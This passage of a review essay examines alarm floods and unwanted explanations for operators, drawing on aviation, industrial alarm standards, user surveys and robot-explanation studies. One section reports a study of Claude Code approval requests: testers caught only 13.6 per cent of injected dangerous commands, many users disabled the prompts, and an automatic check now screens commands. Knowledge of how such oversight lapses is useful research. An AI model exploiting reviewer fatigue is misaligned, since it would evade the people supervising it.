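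Acting first can also create time to look for the cause. In February 2021, the pilots of a Qantas A330 flying from Sydney to Perth got an alert that the cabin air pressure was too low. The alert required them to put on oxygen masks and descend to 10,000 feet. According to Australian Aviation, the director of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) said that distractions delayed both actions. The ATSB noted that if the pilots had put on their masks immediately, they would have had time to continue troubleshooting. Without oxygen, pilots can troubleshoot only for as long as they can think clearly, and putting on a mask extends that time.

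ECAM on the A380 uses a similar order for more complicated faults. It divides alerts into three levels and interrupts a less urgent procedure when a more urgent one appears. During take-off and other critical moments, it holds back many alerts. Each fault appears with its list of actions. A status page showing the failed systems and the limits on the rest of the flight appears only after the crew has cleared the list.

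This ordering doesn't reduce total reading, as Flight 32 shows, and it depends on the system ranking the faults correctly. A crew that works down the list may reach the most informative message late, and at Three Mile Island no ranking would have helped with a misleading light. Designers who withhold the reason therefore need to be more certain that the command is right.

### Limits on alarms

In industrial plants, designers also try to limit how many alarms an operator receives. Two widely used guides are EEMUA 191, from a British association of companies that run industrial plants, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The table gives their main figures per operator.

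| Guide | Situation | Number of alarms | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 | Normal running | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| EEMUA 191 | Normal running | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| EEMUA 191 | Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| EEMUA 191 | First 10 minutes of a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| EEMUA 191 | First 10 minutes of a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive |
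| ISA-18.2 | Long-term average | About 6 an hour | Very likely acceptable |
| ISA-18.2 | Long-term average | About 12 an hour | Maximum manageable |

ISA-18.2 describes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, and advises that plants be in flood less than 1 per cent of the time. At Milford Haven, even if the two operators had shared the alarms equally, each would have had 125 in ten minutes.

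The figures come from industrial experience, including a survey of British plants for the HSE in the late 1990s, and from a judgement about how much work an alarm involves. The operator has to notice the alarm, find the right screen, work out the cause, act and check that the action worked. Ten alarms in ten minutes leave one minute for each. No controlled experiment shows that operators begin to fail just above ten alarms, so the limits are more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of what people can do.

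They are also hard to transfer to explanations because they count alarms rather than words. Replacing 40 alarms with "Drain pump failed; tanks 3 to 6 filling" lowers the count and leaves the operator less to work out, but adding a paragraph of reasons to each of ten alarms gives the operator more to read without changing the count. A designer could instead estimate how long the operator would need to understand everything that arrives in ten minutes and compare that with the time the operator has left after acting. Nobody has established a safe limit for this total comprehension time.

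Counting alarms also gives useful and useless ones equal weight. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Operators who see that many every day have good reason to stop looking at them, and may then miss a new one even if no others go off with it.

### Approval requests from AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents have a similar problem with requests for approval. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it stops before many of these commands and asks the user to allow them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a piece of work.

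Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97 per cent doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. To find out whether they are, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

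Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests, refusing about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the beginning, in which case repetition accounts for only part of the drop.

Catching dangerous requests at this rate takes a lot of time. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to review. A person who catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests would spend about ten hours reviewing for each one they caught.

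According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the requests or told the tool not to ask again about commands of this kind, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and that people give the tool more freedom as they gain experience. Assigning a fixed annoyance cost to each message does not account for users turning the messages off.

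The agent waits for the programmer's answer, however long it takes, so slow reading delays the work but doesn't let a tank overflow, as it could in an emergency. The testers had enough time, so they probably missed dangerous commands because they had stopped expecting to find any. Operators in the first minutes of an accident, by contrast, know that something is wrong but can't read fast enough to find out what.

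Anthropic's study also didn't test explanations, since every tester saw a command without a reason or a warning of its consequences. Adding "This deletes the customer database" might alert someone who would otherwise click through, or people might learn to skip that line too. The high rejection rate for plans doesn't show whether explanations help, because users can reject a plan when they just want the work done differently.

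Anthropic responded by asking users less often. In August 2026, it made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The check lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones, and the tool returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those reviews would be rarer than the old requests, and people might do them more carefully, but the published figures don't include a test of that.

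## Surveys and interviews on unwanted explanations

An explanation can annoy an operator without slowing them down, so researchers use surveys and interviews to study annoyance. Few respondents supervise an automated system, and most are judging an imagined situation.

### Explanations on request

*Explainability as a non-functional requirement* (Chazette and Schneider, 2020) reports an online survey of 107 people in Brazil and Germany, most of them confident software users. Respondents imagined a navigation app suggesting an unfamiliar route for a journey they had made before, and 67 per cent were interested in an explanation. Twenty respondents also had a navigation system in their car, and 19 of them wanted an explanation from it. Chazette and Schneider suggest that drivers need explanations more urgently because they have less time to decide, although they also have less time to read.

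Survey respondents were asked when software should explain itself, and 66 per cent chose only on request, while 28 per cent chose only when something exceptional happens. Four people wanted both, and two never wanted explanations. So people can be curious about an odd route and still not want the app to explain it unasked. A "Why?" button would suit most of them, but an operator with four seconds to act has no time to press it and read the answer.

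The survey also asked people to name three disadvantages of explanations. Chazette and Schneider sorted the answers from 85 people into about 177 statements.

| Disadvantage | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary information | 27% |
| Annoying, inconvenient, tiring or boring | 20% |
| Gets in the way of using the software | 16% |
| Hard to understand | 14% |
| Takes time | 9% |
| Loss of control | 6% |

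Annoyance came up about twice as often as lost time, which is a reason not to measure the burden of explanations only in seconds. But participants were asked to name disadvantages, so the counts reflect what they could think of, not how often explanations had annoyed them. People also disagreed about time, with 16 statements listing lost time as a disadvantage and 12 listing saved time as an advantage. The experimental results on time are also mixed.

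### Which driving situations need an explanation

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 18 people, mostly college students, to watch 38 short driving videos and imagine being passengers in a self-driving car. After each video, they rated how necessary an explanation was from 1 to 10. The videos' average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22.

People's ratings of the same video varied widely. The standard deviation averaged 2.97, compared with about 2.9 if everyone had picked numbers at random. Aggressive drivers gave ratings 18 per cent lower than cautious drivers did.

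Shen and colleagues conclude that people tend to agree about near-crashes and disagree about ordinary driving. Their evidence is largely a comparison of two videos. Ratings varied less for a video of sudden braking (standard deviation 2.11) than for one of a car gradually speeding up (3.41). Near-crashes got higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.18, so whether a video showed a near-crash accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

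If the pattern is real, people most want an explanation when there is least time to give one. But participants gave their ratings after the video had ended, and the question didn't specify when the explanation should come. A passenger may want to know why the car braked so hard but be content to find out ten seconds later.

### Nurses on busy shifts

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care during their regular shifts. Staff tolerated more detailed explanations on quiet evening shifts, but at busy times they wanted only "the bottom line". The researchers noted that some people stopped reading long texts after the first sentence, and described "too much explanation leading to more confusion, not less", particularly under pressure.

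Some staff felt more confident after a short, confident explanation even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic. This is risky if the explanation is wrong, because confident staff have less reason to check it.

The researchers also interviewed six AI experts. One described getting 30 charts at once from an explanation tool and ending up "overwhelmed and angry at the AI". Information overload was one of the themes the researchers had chosen before sorting the experts' answers, so its appearance in the results is not surprising. The nursing interviews are more useful because they took place at work, but six people are too few to show how common a reaction is. Much of the discussion in those interviews was about documentation and training, not supervising a machine.

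People can sound far more patient with explanations when they answer at leisure. In *What Do End-Users Really Want?* (2022), a survey about a health app that detects stress, 73 per cent preferred more detailed explanations. Respondents said they would spend anywhere from one or two minutes to more than five understanding an explanation. A plant's emergency display based on those answers would give operators far too much to read.

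### Why this rather than that

Answering a narrower question can shorten an explanation. A *contrastive* explanation gives the reasons for doing one thing rather than another and leaves out everything the two have in common. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes a software agent that fetches coffee. A full answer to "Why did you get your own staff card?" contains six items, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. An answer to "Why your own card rather than a colleague's?" needs only two items, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent prefers to use it.

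Winikoff then surveyed people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and analysed 104 responses. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. With full explanations, it was 3.17 for one system and 3.0 for the other.

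At the end, all participants saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. But in the two scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, those who had read it earlier were less sure that the system had acted correctly than those who had read no explanation.

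A designer would have missed this by asking people only which explanation they liked. The puzzle experiment in *Graphionale* found a similar gap on hard verbal puzzles, where people preferred text but caught more mistakes with diagrams. Winikoff's survey didn't measure whether people caught mistakes. Both systems were trustworthy, so higher trust was appropriate, but the same explanation might also raise trust in a system that was wrong.

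Contrastive explanations can also make the wrong comparison. In one pancake scenario, the explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that this may be why people preferred the full explanation. The system has to guess which comparison to make unless an operator asks a question that specifies it, such as "Why did you close the valve instead of slowing the pump?"

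*REX* (2024) is an online study of robots that run into problems and fix them without help. People trusted the robot more, and were more satisfied with it, when it explained the reasoning behind the problem and the repair than when it named only the type of problem. The study can't show how people would react to a repair made without an explanation, because the robot made no repair in the condition without an explanation.

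### Putting preferences into a robot's plan

A system could estimate what each person wants and plan its explanations accordingly. Halilovic, Krivic and Canal (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation*, treat explaining as one of a robot's possible actions, alongside moving and carrying out a task. The robot holds a probability for each of four preferences:

- text or pictures
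- rich or poor detail
- a short or long explanation
- a local or global scope

The plan's reward is higher when the task succeeds and the explanation fits the person's preferences. In the example, a robot librarian brings a visitor a book too late and has to explain itself. The robot picks a value for each preference at random, weighted by the probabilities, and shapes the explanation to match.

Choosing at random allows for changing preferences but also causes mistakes. If a person prefers text 80 per cent of the time, a robot that chooses text with the same probability matches the preference 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A robot that always uses text matches it 80 per cent of the time. Halilovic and colleagues set the probabilities by hand and did not test the plan on people.

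None of the four preferences is for silence. A designer could add it to the explain-or-not rule by letting w be the probability that the person wants an explanation, and charging for annoyance only when they don't:

(q₁ − q₀) · V > c · t + (1 − w) · a

Suppose an explanation has a benefit of 20, reading it costs 8, and the annoyance costs another 20 if the operator didn't want it. The system should then explain if w, the probability that the operator wants the explanation, is above 0.4. If the benefit were 50, the system should explain even to an operator who certainly didn't want it, because the total cost would be at most 28. This matters for safety, since an operator may not want the explanation that would expose a broken sensor.

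Estimating w is difficult. Shen and colleagues trained a program to predict from a car's camera when passengers need an explanation, using 1,103 videos that five people had rated. Its best score was 0.68, which means that given one moment that needed an explanation and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about two times in three, compared with about half the time for guessing. A system could also learn directly from its user. In *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (2020), a robot updates its explanations, and if necessary its route, after the user responds.

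### Repetition and familiarity

Even a good estimate of w would have to change as messages repeat. One respondent to Chazette and Schneider's survey wrote that "explaining what is already known makes information boring and irrelevant".

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied repeated explanations with 55 people who helped a robot fill a shelf. Over four rounds, the robot failed to handle nine of the 16 objects and asked for help. Its shortest explanation was "I can't carry the object". In a longer one, it added that the object was too heavy for its arm, and in the longest, it also described what it had already managed to do. Three groups each heard a constant level of detail. Two other groups heard explanations that got shorter, gradually shrinking to nothing in one group and going straight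 from the longest to the shortest in the other.

People's satisfaction in a round depended on both the explanation they had just heard and what the robot had told them earlier, so a fixed cost can't represent the value of a message. With only 11 people in each group, the experiment is weak evidence about how quickly explanations should shrink. It also can't show how much time shorter explanations save, because the researchers started timing only when the robot finished speaking.

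People don't always tire of repeated explanations. *Time2Stop* (2024) tested prompts that urge people to put down their phones. Receptivity to prompts that adapted to the user rose over time by 64 per cent with explanations and by 19 per cent without them. But these trends exclude the start of the study, when receptivity dropped sharply, and even with explanations the correlation between receptivity and time was weak (0.16).

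Familiarity with software may affect how much explanation people want less than expected. Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, gave 58 people a quiz on office software and web browsers and asked how they would like the software to explain its functions. Most preferred short text with a moderate amount of detail, and their knowledge was not significantly correlated with how much detail they wanted. With so few people, a correlation had to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a weaker one. It also asked about explanations such as what a button does, and the result may not apply to explanations that operators hear repeatedly. An expert might want as much detail as a beginner about an unfamiliar button but still be tired of hearing why the same valve closed again.

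### When annoyance becomes a safety cost

Some people in Chazette and Schneider's survey objected to explanations they couldn't disable. Shen and colleagues suggest that too many explanations could lead passengers to turn them off or ignore an important one, though they also say passengers might not mind. They did not test any of these possibilities.

The evidence from behaviour is indirect. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), researchers wanted some users of a tutoring system to spend more time on its explanations. They added a box that asked for confirmation when someone tried to close an explanation before 27 seconds, the median time that more attentive users had spent. A box like this might help a student, but it would be dangerous for an operator who needs to act. The programmers who bypassed Claude Code's approval requests are closer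 to operators, but those requests gave no reasons.

None of these researchers followed operators who could switch explanations off, so nobody knows how often operators would do so or how many errors would follow. Even a small chance of it could matter. For example, a routine explanation might be worth 2 points after subtracting its reading time, but have a 1 in 200 chance of making the operator switch all explanations off. If the operator would then miss a later explanation worth 1,000 points, the average loss is 5 points, which is more than the 2 points gained, so the system should leave the routine explanation out. A designer could measure the chance by giving operators an off switch for several weeks, varying the number of routine explanations and recording who uses the switch. The designer could then simulate faults to see whether those operators miss more of the system's mistakes.
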